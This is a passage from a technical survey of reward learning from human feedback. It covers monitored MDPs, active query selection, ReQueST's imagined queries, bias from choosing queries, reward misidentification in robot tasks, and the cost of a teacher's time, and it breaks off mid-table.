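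The learner also has to decide how to handle missing ratings. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested three methods with a simulated plant-watering robot that could ask to be watched, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When the robot treated missing ratings as zero, it kept asking to be watched all the time. When it ignored unrated steps, it asked whenever it watered a plant. When it used a reward model to fill in the missing ratings, it learned to water properly and then stopped asking.

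This solution eventually needs a rating for every kind of situation, but some rewards may stay hidden however much the learner explores. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the learner assume the worst about such rewards. Suppose going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the learner can never see which. It should go up, even though it may miss the treasure.

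However, the learner doesn't know in advance whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it assumed the worst from the start, it might never look. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two types of episode. In *optimise* episodes, the learner assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has never seen one. In *observe* episodes, it ignores its estimates of the environment's rewards and goes looking for ratings it has never had. The main incentive to retry an action after $n$ attempts without a rating is

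$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

an upper limit on the probability that the next attempt will produce one. With $\beta = 3$, this falls from 0.95 after one attempt to 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the learner looks less and less often.

The number of steps at which the learner does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy has a proven limit proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the teacher notices only one action in 20, the limit is 20 times as high as if she notices every one. A proof for a simpler setting shows that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

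The method beat the previous best algorithm on 43 of 48 small simulated benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In a separate maze where some rewards were permanently hidden, it learned to avoid the places with hidden rewards, while the older algorithm kept visiting them. But the hidden rewards were all −10, the lowest possible value, so a cautious learner was bound to do well. The method also counts visits to every state, which limits it to small environments.

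This kind of caution would not protect the delivery robot. The robot assumes the worst about the tunnel only while it is trying to do well. In an observe episode it is looking for ratings, so it would head for the tunnel because nobody had rated it, and would cross known hazards to get there.

### Guessing the hidden rewards from the visible ones

If the reward model uses features, the learner sometimes doesn't need to go somewhere new to be rated there. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave their watering robot ratings only in the left half of a room. It watered the plants in the right half about equally well, because the plants looked the same in both halves.

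Then they added cacti to the right half, where the robot lost a point for watering one. The robot had no ratings for watering a cactus, and it watered them about as often as it watered the plants. The reward model's average squared error was more than two billion times as large for unrated behaviour as for rated behaviour. Since the rewards differ by only a point or two, most of that ratio must come from an almost perfect fit to the rated half, and that fit did not reveal the mistake about cacti.

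One remedy uses 500 reward models trained on the same ratings. Before each policy update, the learner draws ten of them and improves its policy according to the one that predicts the worst outcome. The test took place in a garden where the learner had seen ratings for plants and cacti, but met new kinds of plant in the unrated half. A learner with an ordinary reward model watered one new kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious learner watered it about 80% less often, and watered familiar plants slightly more. If the new plants had needed water, watering them less would have been a mistake.

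### Explore first, then ask

In active reinforcement learning, the learner pays for ratings but can find out for free where its actions lead. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, take advantage of this by finishing all the exploration before the teacher rates anything. Their method has four steps:

1. The learner explores without ratings. It gives itself a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and plans routes that collect as much of this bonus as possible.
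2. It chooses a small set of queries from the resulting recording.
3. The teacher marks each query good or bad, and the learner fits a reward model to her answers.
4. The learner works out a policy from the recording and the reward model, without acting again.

To choose queries, the learner considers pairs of models, $f$ and $f'$, that nearly agree about the queries it has chosen so far. It then picks the recorded state-action pair $z$ about which two such models could differ most:

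$$z_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_z \; \max_{f,f'} \,|f(z) - f'(z)|.$$

This doesn't depend on any answers, so the teacher can get the whole set in one batch and rate it when convenient.

Let $f^*(z)$ be the probability that the teacher calls $z$ good. Kong and Yang define $z$ as truly good if this probability is above one half, and assume that

$$\big|f^*(z) - \tfrac12\big| > \Delta$$

for every state and action. The *noise margin* $\Delta$ measures how clearly the teacher's answers favour the right label. A teacher who is always right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3.

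They prove that, with high probability, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy after about

$$\frac{H\,d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ measures how complicated the teacher's judgements are, which for a weighted sum is roughly the number of features. If the teacher were right only 55% of the time, the margin would shrink to 0.05 and the bound would be 36 times as high as for the teacher who is right 80% of the time.

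The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy must be. Every action is either good or bad, so once the model scores each good action in the recording above one half and each bad one below it, its rewards for the recording are exactly right. Any further improvement has to come from more exploration rather than more ratings. The learner can also reuse the recording for another task and ask only for new ratings.

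In a small simulated world with a simulated teacher, the learner needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive learning, which doesn't actively choose its queries, needed about 200. To get within 0.01, the learner needed about 150 queries and 2,000 steps of exploration. With the number of queries fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 when the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

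The margin assumption rules out borderline cases, where a teacher would be almost as likely to say "good" as "bad". It also makes her majority answer correct by definition, so if she misunderstands what she sees and makes the same mistake every time, the learner will adopt that mistake with great confidence. The guarantee does not cover a misspecified model either.

Exploration is the greater risk, because the learner tries to reach everything it can without any ratings to teach it to avoid the tunnel. That is acceptable in a simulator or a padded laboratory, but not on a public road. Kong and Yang also prove a version of their result for a learner that uses a recording someone else has already made. This version needs about the same number of queries, but the quality of the policy depends on how often the recording includes what the best policy would do.

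### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, show the teacher behaviour that never happened. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), starts with recordings of a learner acting at random, with no teacher present. From these it learns which starting states are likely and what each action leads to. The resulting environment model gives a path $\tau$ the likelihood

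$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The learner then builds a query from scratch by searching for the path that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

$J$ is an acquisition function, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the path must be. At $\lambda = 0$, the path may include impossible movements. At the strictest setting, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\lambda = \infty$, every step must follow the model's predictions.

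In each round, the learner creates one path for each of four acquisition functions. The last column describes what the paths looked like in a car-racing game.

| What the path maximises | Purpose | Typical path in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models | Settle uncertain cases | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose behaviour the model wrongly considers good | Drives down the road and takes a turn |
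| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | Leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Distance from paths already rated | Add variety while uncertainty estimates are poor | Stays still |

The teacher labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, the learner retrains its reward models, and the process repeats. She can stop when the paths the model rates highest and lowest look right to her. The learner acts on what it has learned only after she stops, by planning ahead with the same environment model.

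Having the teacher rate paths with high predicted reward can reveal a reward model's mistake before it does any harm. In a navigation task, the learner started with a few demonstrations in which positions near the start were labelled neutral and those at the goal, farther up and to the right, were labelled good. The reward model wrongly predicted high reward even farther in that direction. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, and the teacher's labels corrected the error.

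### What the tests of ReQueST found

The teacher in all three tests was a program that knew the right labels. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two learners that could ask only about what they did or saw in the training environment. One chose actions to maximise the reward predicted by its current reward model, and the other acted at random. In the image test, both learners simply asked about ordinary training images.

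| Test | What changed after training | Result for ReQueST | Best realism setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5–9 in training, 0–4 afterwards | Much more accurate than asking about training images | Intermediate |
| Crossing a square to a goal | Start moved to the corner near a trap | Never entered the trap; the other learners never succeeded | $\lambda = 0$ |
| Driving in a racing game | Nothing | Higher score than both other learners | $\lambda = \infty$ |

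In the navigation test, ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state in the test data, although the learner had visited none of them while the teacher was labelling. The other learners rarely reached the trap in training and didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states. After the starting point moved, they ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

But this test was very favourable to imagined queries. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the environment model by hand, so the learner didn't have to discover them. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, which the real learner could never make, but the program rating it only checked whether the point was inside the trap. They describe the setup as a sanity check in which $\lambda = 0$ should do best. A learner that asked about random points on the map also learned to classify the states, but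 more slowly. Most of the safety gain therefore probably came from being able to ask about unvisited places, and the acquisition functions mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

The digit test also gave ReQueST some advantage, because its image model had seen all ten digits and the training environment had only five. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation learners in their original training environments, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined queries helped when the learner would later face something that was rare in its training.

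In the racing game, training and testing used the same kind of start and track, but ordinary driving produced few examples of leaving the road. Removing the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most. In the other two tests, queries on which the reward models disagreed were the most useful. Queries chosen for novelty helped at first with the digits but later became repetitive and wasted ratings. Each result comes from only three runs.

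### When the simulation is wrong

Suppose the delivery robot learns its environment model from recordings made in dry weather. It shows the teacher a simulated trip through a dry tunnel, and she calls it good. The robot then plans with the same model, predicts a dry tunnel, and drives into deep water. The teacher's rating and the reward model were both right, but neither contained any information about the flood, so more ratings of the same simulation wouldn't help.

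A low $\lambda$ might let the search produce a picture of a flooded tunnel, and the teacher would mark it unsafe. But the robot would still drive in, because its model would predict that the tunnel was dry. A high $\lambda$ makes such a picture less likely to appear, because realism here means similarity to the recordings, in which floods and other disasters are rare or absent.

The teacher may also be unable to tell what an unrealistic path shows. When Reddy and colleagues searched freely for paths in the racing game, the paths were incomprehensible even at high values of $\lambda$. They had to start each path from a real recorded image and keep it closer to the model's predictions. Longer clips are more likely to contain errors. If each simulated step had a 2% chance of going visibly wrong, only about 36% of 50-step clips, the length used in the game, would have no visible errors. When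 a program supplies the labels, we can't tell how often a person would misjudge the flawed clips.

Even a perfect simulation may not help if the consequences take too long to judge. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of running a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments.

Collecting the recordings also carries some of the risk that imagined queries are meant to avoid, because a robot acting at random may enter the tunnel before the teacher has rated anything. Reddy and colleagues point out that one set of recordings can serve many later tasks, which spreads that risk across them. They also suggest using safe expert demonstrations and examples of past failures. The failures would matter more for the delivery robot, because an expert who always avoids the flooded tunnel leaves no record of what happens inside it.

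## How does the choice of queries change the goal that is inferred?

Most of the clips ReQueST shows the teacher are unusually good, unusually bad or unusually confusing. In the simplest case, this lopsided sample doesn't distort the learner's idea of what the teacher wants. That case also shows what has to go wrong before the choice of queries does any harm.

### When the selection rule cancels out

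Let $q_t$ be the learner's query number $t$, $y_t$ the teacher's rating, and $D_{t-1}$ all the queries and ratings before it. Suppose the learner picks $q_t$ by looking only at $D_{t-1}$, perhaps with some random numbers thrown in. Suppose also that the rating depends only on the query and on the teacher's goal $r$. The probability of the whole record is then

$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_t P(q_t \mid D_{t-1})\; P(y_t \mid q_t, r).$$

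The selection probabilities don't depend on the goal, so they cancel in Bayes's rule, as the policy's action probabilities did earlier, leaving only the prior and the ratings. If one learner asks ten questions at random, another asks the same ten after hours of calculation, and both get the same answers, they should hold the same beliefs about the goal. The probability of stopping cancels too, because the learner bases that decision on the same record.

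A learner also can't choose a query that it expects to shift its beliefs toward a particular goal. In the earlier example, the vacuum cleaner starts with a probability of 0.5 for the dust goal. This would rise to 0.75 if the teacher called its noisy pass through the kitchen good, and fall to 0.125 if she called it bad. These answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$. Every other query has the same average. The choice of query does affect how much the cleaner learns, and if two goals predict the same answers to everything it asks, their relative odds don't change.

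The cancellation fails if whoever chooses the queries uses knowledge from outside the record. Suppose a technician already knows that the owner hates noise and picks clips that are nearly all noisy. That choice is evidence about the goal, which a learner loses if it ignores how the clips were chosen.

The argument also assumes that the true goal is one of those the learner is considering. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) reports that David MacKay noticed the lopsided sample in 1992 and dismissed the problem with a Bayesian argument of this kind. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth object that his argument only works for a well-specified model.

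### Three pairs of speeds, three goals

Suppose the teacher rates a robot's speed $v$, anywhere between 0 and 2, as

$$v(2-v).$$

The teacher likes a speed of 1 best and rates it 1. She rates both standing still and moving at full speed 0. The learner models reward as a straight-line function of speed, so it can represent "faster is better" or "slower is better" but not "moderate is best". The learner asks her about two speeds, and she answers without noise.

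| Speeds in the queries | Ratings | Fitted line | Conclusion | Speed it chooses | True rating of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | $v$ | Faster is better | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | $2-v$ | Slower is better | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Speed doesn't matter | Any | Between 0 and 1 |

The learner infers three different goals, even though the teacher has only one and never makes a mistake. For any two speeds $a$ and $b$, the slope of the line is $2-(a+b)$, so the learner concludes that faster is better whenever its two queries average less than 1. More ratings at the same speeds don't correct this. If the teacher's answers were noisy, a thousand ratings at 0 and 1 would only make the learner more certain that it should go as fast as possible.

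The algebra of the cancellation still holds. The learner's belief is correct for someone who is sure that the goal is a straight line. But no straight line matches the actual goal, and the line that comes closest depends on which behaviours the learner asks the teacher to rate.

If the teacher is still there when the learner first drives at speed 2, she rates it 0 where the model predicted 2. A straight line can't fit all three ratings, so checking the fit now reveals the mistake. A learner that only refits the line gets a flat one at 1/3 and infers that speed doesn't matter.

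### How efficient queries hide the error

A statistician who believed in the straight line would choose the queries in the last row of the table. If each rating has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated slope after $n$ ratings is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average speed in the queries. To make this small, the speeds should be as far from their average as possible, which means half the queries at 0 and half at 2. The variance is then $\sigma^2/n$. Splitting the queries between 0 and 1 gives $4\sigma^2/n$, so the learner would need four times as many ratings for the same precision.

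The same reasoning keeps the learner away from the middle. After $n$ ratings divided between 0 and 2, the variance of the predicted rating at speed $v$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(v-1)^2\big).$$

The variance of the learner's prediction is largest at the two end speeds and smallest at speed 1. A rule that asks for ratings where the variance is largest will therefore keep choosing the ends, and so will one that maximises information gain. With 100 ratings and noise of 0.1, the learner predicts a rating of 0 at speed 1, with a standard error of 0.01. The true rating is 1, a hundred standard errors away. The error can't be detected from the ratings collected, because a straight line can always pass through the averages at two speeds.

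*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general trade-off. A more restrictive assumption about how feedback relates to the goal leaves fewer possible goals, which reduces the error a learner can measure. But if the assumption is also less realistic, it increases another error of unknown size.

In this example, the learner can test whether a line fits while losing little precision. If it moves 10 of its 100 queries to speed 1, the standard error of the slope rises by about 5%. The best line is then nearly flat at 0.1, but the ten ratings at speed 1 average about 1, and noise can't plausibly explain the gap. A curve with a $v^2$ term would fit all three speeds exactly.

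### Correcting for the choice of queries

Farquhar and colleagues look for a correction that works without fixing the model. A learner's model is usually meant to do well on average over a whole pool of cases. If the learner picks the cases that are hardest for the model, the average error over those cases doesn't match the average over the pool, so training minimises the wrong quantity.

Their remedy gives each rating a weight when the learner fits its model. With $N$ clips in the pool and $M$ ratings in all, the weight for rating number $m$ is

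$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,p_m}-1\right),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability with which the learner picked that clip from those left. Under random choice, $p_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. In a large pool, a clip that was twice as likely to come up as under random choice gets a weight of about a half. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any fixed model, the weighted average error equals the average over the whole population in expectation.

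The formula works only if every clip has some chance of being selected. A learner that always picks the highest-scoring query doesn't meet this condition, but it would if it picked a small share of its queries at random.

The weights were tested on ordinary prediction problems, with no behaviour to rate and no human teacher. When a straight line was fitted to curved data, the weights brought it close to the line that labels for the whole pool would have produced. When neural networks were trained to classify images, the weights made them slightly worse in most tests and never clearly better.

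Their explanation is that two errors had been cancelling each other out. A large network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low. Actively chosen examples are harder than typical ones, which makes the training error look too high. The weights remove only the second error, which leaves the network more prone to overfitting. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this with a type of network that overfits very little. Under this explanation, the weights should have helped that network, but they didn't, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

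Even when the weights work as intended, they recover only what the learner would have concluded from the pool. Suppose 45% of the robot's recorded clips show it standing still, 45% show it at speed 1 and 10% show it at speed 2. The learner asks 45 questions about speed 0, 10 about speed 1 and 45 about speed 2. Without weights, the line it fits is flat. The weights are roughly 1 for speed 0, 4.5 for speed 1 and 0.22 for speed 2, which give the line a slope of 0.37. This is exactly the best line for the pool, but because the pool contains so little fast driving, the line makes the robot drive at full speed, which the teacher rates 0.

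### Errors that no longer cancel

The learner's model of the teacher can also be wrong. Suppose she is usually out of earshot of the kitchen and rates noisy cleaning there 0.3 too high. In the bedroom she is oversensitive and rates it 0.3 too low. If half the queries come from each room, the errors cancel, and the learner estimates her tolerance for noise fairly accurately. If 90% come from the kitchen, it overestimates her tolerance by $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.24$.

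Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, where a language model judges comparisons between chatbot answers. The judge's errors may cancel out on a random sample of comparisons but not on the comparisons a learner selects, so checking the judge against people on a random sample isn't enough.

They tested several selection rules with 17 such judges on records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each learner received a few human judgements and 256 to 1,024 from the language model. The score is regret, in thousandths, measured against a model fitted to a separate set of human comparisons.

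| How the learner chose comparisons for the judge | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new judgements at all | 8.9 |
| At random | 4.9 |
| Where the predicted answer was most uncertain (entropy) | 13.4 |
| A standard optimal design | 2.5 |
| Du and colleagues' design | 2.0 |

A learner that used the entropy rule, asking where it was most uncertain, did worse than if it had asked nothing. Du and colleagues' design favours comparisons that help separate the judge's biases from what people want, and gives more weight to what would change the policy. But the standard design also halved regret compared with random choice, so careful selection isn't harmful in itself when the judge is biased. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage under the entropy rule came from the judges' errors and how much from asking nearly identical questions.

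A learner benefits from information about where the teacher's answers are unreliable. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is systematically biased in a small share of situations. He proves a guarantee for a learner that can identify those situations and concentrates its queries on them. If they make up 5% of the total, an average of 19 in every 20 random queries will be about other situations.

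### Learning the wrong feature

A model may be flexible enough to represent the true goal and still learn a different one that fits the same ratings. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this *reward misidentification*. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm feeds a patient by bringing a spoon close to her mouth. Nearly every recorded movement approaches from in front of the face, so ranking the recordings by how close the spoon gets to the mouth gives almost the same order as ranking them by how far it moves toward the back of the head. The reward model learned the second rule, and the robot tried to move the spoon past the patient's mouth to behind her head.

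A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
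| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fault was in the learned reward, not the training algorithm, which had successfully optimised that reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a score of 277 and the good one 124, while their true scores were −27 and 129.

More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but made little difference in the other two tasks. Removing some of the reward model's inputs sometimes worked better. In the reaching task, the arm had learned to fold up and spin because fast movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings. Its performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements from the model's input. This didn't solve the problem in feeding, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth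 is relevant to the task.

Language models have the same problem with different features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists an answer's length and style as typical cues that a reward model may pick up even though they don't affect how good the answer is.

### Can better queries separate the features?

In principle, a single well-chosen query would rule out the goal "as far back as possible". If the teacher saw the spoon go behind the patient's head, she would object, and that goal would no longer fit her answers. Results so far are less encouraging.

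Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons as their learner trained. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs of the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the older recordings. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. They describe this test as preliminary. They compared every new run instead of selecting informative ones, so the test provides little evidence about active selection.

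*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested active selection in six small grid worlds with built-in false clues. In one, the learner carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the learner goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water is a nearly perfect sign of success, so the learner may infer that the goal is to stand still anywhere. Choosing comparisons by information gain raised the average return in one of the six worlds from 8.7 to 13.3 and lowered it in another from 12.9 to 7.3. With five runs each, the results were often indistinguishable from those of a standard learner.

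Chen and colleagues' own method did better, scoring 17.7 and 18.1 in the same two worlds. It picks a recording by information gain, then asks the teacher enough questions to find its place in a ranked list. The four or five comparisons needed to place a new recording among 20 show how it compares with all of them. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong, and part of the benefit may come from the extra comparisons that the ranking implies. The answers also contained little noise, which matters because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place relative to many others.

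If every sampled reward model has picked up the same false clue, the models won't disagree about it, so choosing queries by information gain won't expose it. The pool also has to contain a recording that separates the false clue from the feature the teacher cares about.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can learn the wrong goal when two features always appear together in the queries. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every training comparison the larger cube was red. The reward model predicted 98% of new comparisons correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so its predictions depended mostly on colour.

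One study added reasons to the comparisons instead of looking for better comparisons. A program attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to each answer, and the learner had to explain each preference using only the part of its description of the clip that matched the sentence. Trained on picking and placing together, this learner scored 82% on the picking task with swapped colours, compared with 60% for the same learner without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it scored 78%. But the program always gave the right reason, and real teachers may not know why they prefer a clip. One comparison between a large blue cube and a small red one would provide much of the same information, if the learner could find or imagine it.

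Queries aimed at one feature can also distort the rest of the goal. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the learner starts with weights for some features and asks targeted questions about those its designers left out. It quickly learns that the missing features matter, but the questions don't show how to weigh them against the known ones. The weight vector also has a fixed maximum length, so when one weight grows, others may have to shrink. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the vacuum cleaner begins with a weight of 1 on dust. If it learns from such questions to put 0.6 on quiet, its weight on dust falls to 0.8, although the teacher never compared dust with noise.

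### When the rating depends on earlier behaviour

All of this assumes that a teacher gives the same behaviour the same rating every time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and +50 (generous praise).

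The dog wasn't really learning. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the last round it took the same passable route in every group, avoiding the green squares but not taking the shortest path. The table shows how people rated the first step of that route.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Expected sign if ratings measure improvement |
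|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight across the green squares | +9.8 | Positive |
| Passable: the same detour | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | Negative |

People praised the step after bad behaviour and punished it otherwise, so ratings depend on what the teacher has seen before. Improvement alone doesn't seem to explain the ratings, since a dog that repeats itself (middle row) has got neither better nor worse, yet it received the lowest average. Perhaps people punish a dog for failing to improve. The ratings also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations above 20.

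The probability of a rating is now $P(y_t \mid q_t, D_{t-1}, r)$, which depends on the earlier queries. The selection rule still cancels if the learner's model of the teacher includes this dependence. Otherwise, the order of the queries changes the inferred goal. For example, the learner infers that the teacher wants the passable route if it shows that route after a string of failures, but that she doesn't want it if it shows the route after a string of successes.

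Old ratings become misleading in the same way. Suppose bad, passable and good behaviour are worth 0, 10 and 20, and the teacher rates the difference from what the learner usually does. Early on, when the learner usually behaves badly, passable behaviour gets +10. Much later, when the learner usually behaves well, good behaviour gets 0. A learner that stores all its ratings together and treats them as fixed scores will prefer passable behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, avoids this because it doesn't keep ratings as scores.

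COACH requires the teacher to have an accurate idea of the current policy, which she gets by watching the learner. Query selection can distort that idea. If she mostly sees clips that the learner is unsure about, or imagined disasters like those ReQueST generates, she may think the learner behaves worse than it does and rate it more generously. Nobody has measured this effect, but the dog experiment gives reason to expect it. Mixing in clips of ordinary behaviour, or telling her that the clips are not typical, might reduce it.

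### What silence means

Sometimes the teacher says nothing. TAMER skips those moments, but silence can be as informative as a rating. Suppose she stays silent after a correct action with probability $s_c$ and after a wrong one with probability $s_w$. When she says nothing, Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{s_c}{s_w}.$$

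One teacher praises 90% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of wrong ones, so she stays silent after a correct action with probability $s_c = 0.1$ and after a wrong one with probability $s_w = 0.9$. If an action seemed equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence lowers the probability that it was right to 0.1. Silence from another teacher, who speaks up mainly to correct mistakes, raises that probability to 0.9. If a teacher wasn't watching, her silence leaves it at 0.5.

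*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents two learning algorithms that treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. One of them infers that strategy during training. In tests with people, the two algorithms learned a simple choice task faster than algorithms that treat feedback as numbers. A longer study by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, confirmed that users give feedback in many ways, so no single interpretation of silence suits everyone.

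A teacher's silence also selects which behaviour gets rated, but that selection depends on her goal, so its probability doesn't cancel when the learner infers the goal. If a teacher only ever praises and her silent moments are dropped, the learner's record will contain only good ratings.

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, one simulated teacher skipped any comparison in which both clips were poor, and the learner discarded those pairs. The learner's reward model predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on a perfect teacher's answers, but the resulting policy was far worse. The learner would have learned the difference between bad and terrible behaviour from the skipped pairs.

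### Checks that could reveal a wrong goal

The simplest check is to set aside some of the budget for random queries and keep their ratings out of the training data. In the speed example, a learner that has queried only speeds 0 and 2 predicts a rating of 0 at every speed. With noise of 0.1, a rating above 0.2 would suggest that this prediction is wrong, and 89% of the speeds between 0 and 2 have a true rating above 0.2. Two random queries would probably be enough to reveal the mistake.

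The learner can also use the reserve to check its model, by fitting one version to the queries it chose and another to the random ones. If the model is well specified, the two should agree apart from noise. In the speed example they might disagree, with one line sloping steeply upwards and the other hardly at all. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend their weights for estimating a finished model's error from actively chosen cases, since overfitting to those cases is no longer an issue at that stage.

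Finding rare mistakes requires a much larger reserve. If the reward model is wrong about 1% of the pool, about 300 random queries are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of those clips. A reserve also can't reveal errors about behaviour that the pool leaves out. The feeding robot's reward model passed this kind of test, with 97.6% accuracy on new comparisons from the same source.

To catch that error, the teacher has to judge what the trained policy does. The feeding robot failed on 40% of its attempts, so watching five attempts would have given her a 92% chance of seeing a failure. She could also compare a few runs of the new policy with older ones that she liked. If the reward model scores the new runs much higher but she doesn't prefer them, the model has learned the wrong goal. Where a failure would be dangerous, she can watch a simulation instead, although this carries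 the risks described earlier.

Tien and colleagues found that even comparing a learned reward directly with the true reward can mislead if the comparison uses the wrong behaviour. They measured the distance between rewards, where 0 means equivalent. On the training data, a reward model trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). On behaviour from policy training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

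A developer can also examine the reward model directly. Tien and colleagues calculated how a small change in each input would affect the predicted reward at every moment of a run. In a correct reward model for feeding, moving the spoon further back should raise the predicted reward until the spoon reaches the mouth and lower it after that. In the model they trained, moving the spoon further back always raised it. This check requires no extra ratings, but the developer must know what pattern to expect, which is harder with video or text than with the position of a spoon.

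Other checks test a specific suspicion. If the learner may have confused size with colour, the teacher can rate a clip with the colours swapped. If her standards may have shifted, she can rate the same clip twice, once after seeing good behaviour and once after seeing bad behaviour. A large difference between the two ratings means the learner needs to model how what she has seen affects her ratings, and her earlier ratings aren't directly comparable with her later ones.

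## What does each query cost the teacher, and when should the learner ask?

Random checks and trial runs of the finished policy take more of the teacher's time. So far we have measured that time by counting ratings, but some ratings take many times as much effort as others.

### Why a count of ratings misstates effort

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed 18 people as they taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. When the robot poured some cereal and asked whether that was right, the question took 14.1 seconds on average, because the person had to watch the whole movement. The answer took 3.3 seconds, so about 80% of the time went on watching. When the robot asked for a new demonstration, the question took 7.4 seconds and the answer 24.1, so this type of query took much more of the teacher's time, even though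 each type counts as one query.

Watching time also depends on how much the teacher must see before she can judge. White and colleagues' participants, who gave 14 ratings a minute, watched clips of 50 steps. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, clips of that length proved too short to judge properly, so participants watched up to 200 steps. Conversations take longer still, with people in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needing nearly a minute on average to judge each one, about 13 times as long as White and colleagues' participants needed for a clip.

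A teacher who is busy with something else must also stop, work out what the robot is doing, and then find her place again. She gets tired as well. Suppose a query asks for a yes-or-no answer about her goal, and the learner considers both answers equally likely. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, her answer provides 0.53 bits of information. If fatigue lowers her accuracy to 70%, her answer provides only 0.12 bits, so the learner needs more than four answers at 70% accuracy to replace one at 90%.

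The method that needs the fewest queries may not be the quickest. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a computer which words are positive and which are negative. It measured response times with crowd workers and simulated the answers from existing human data.

| Query | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
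| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
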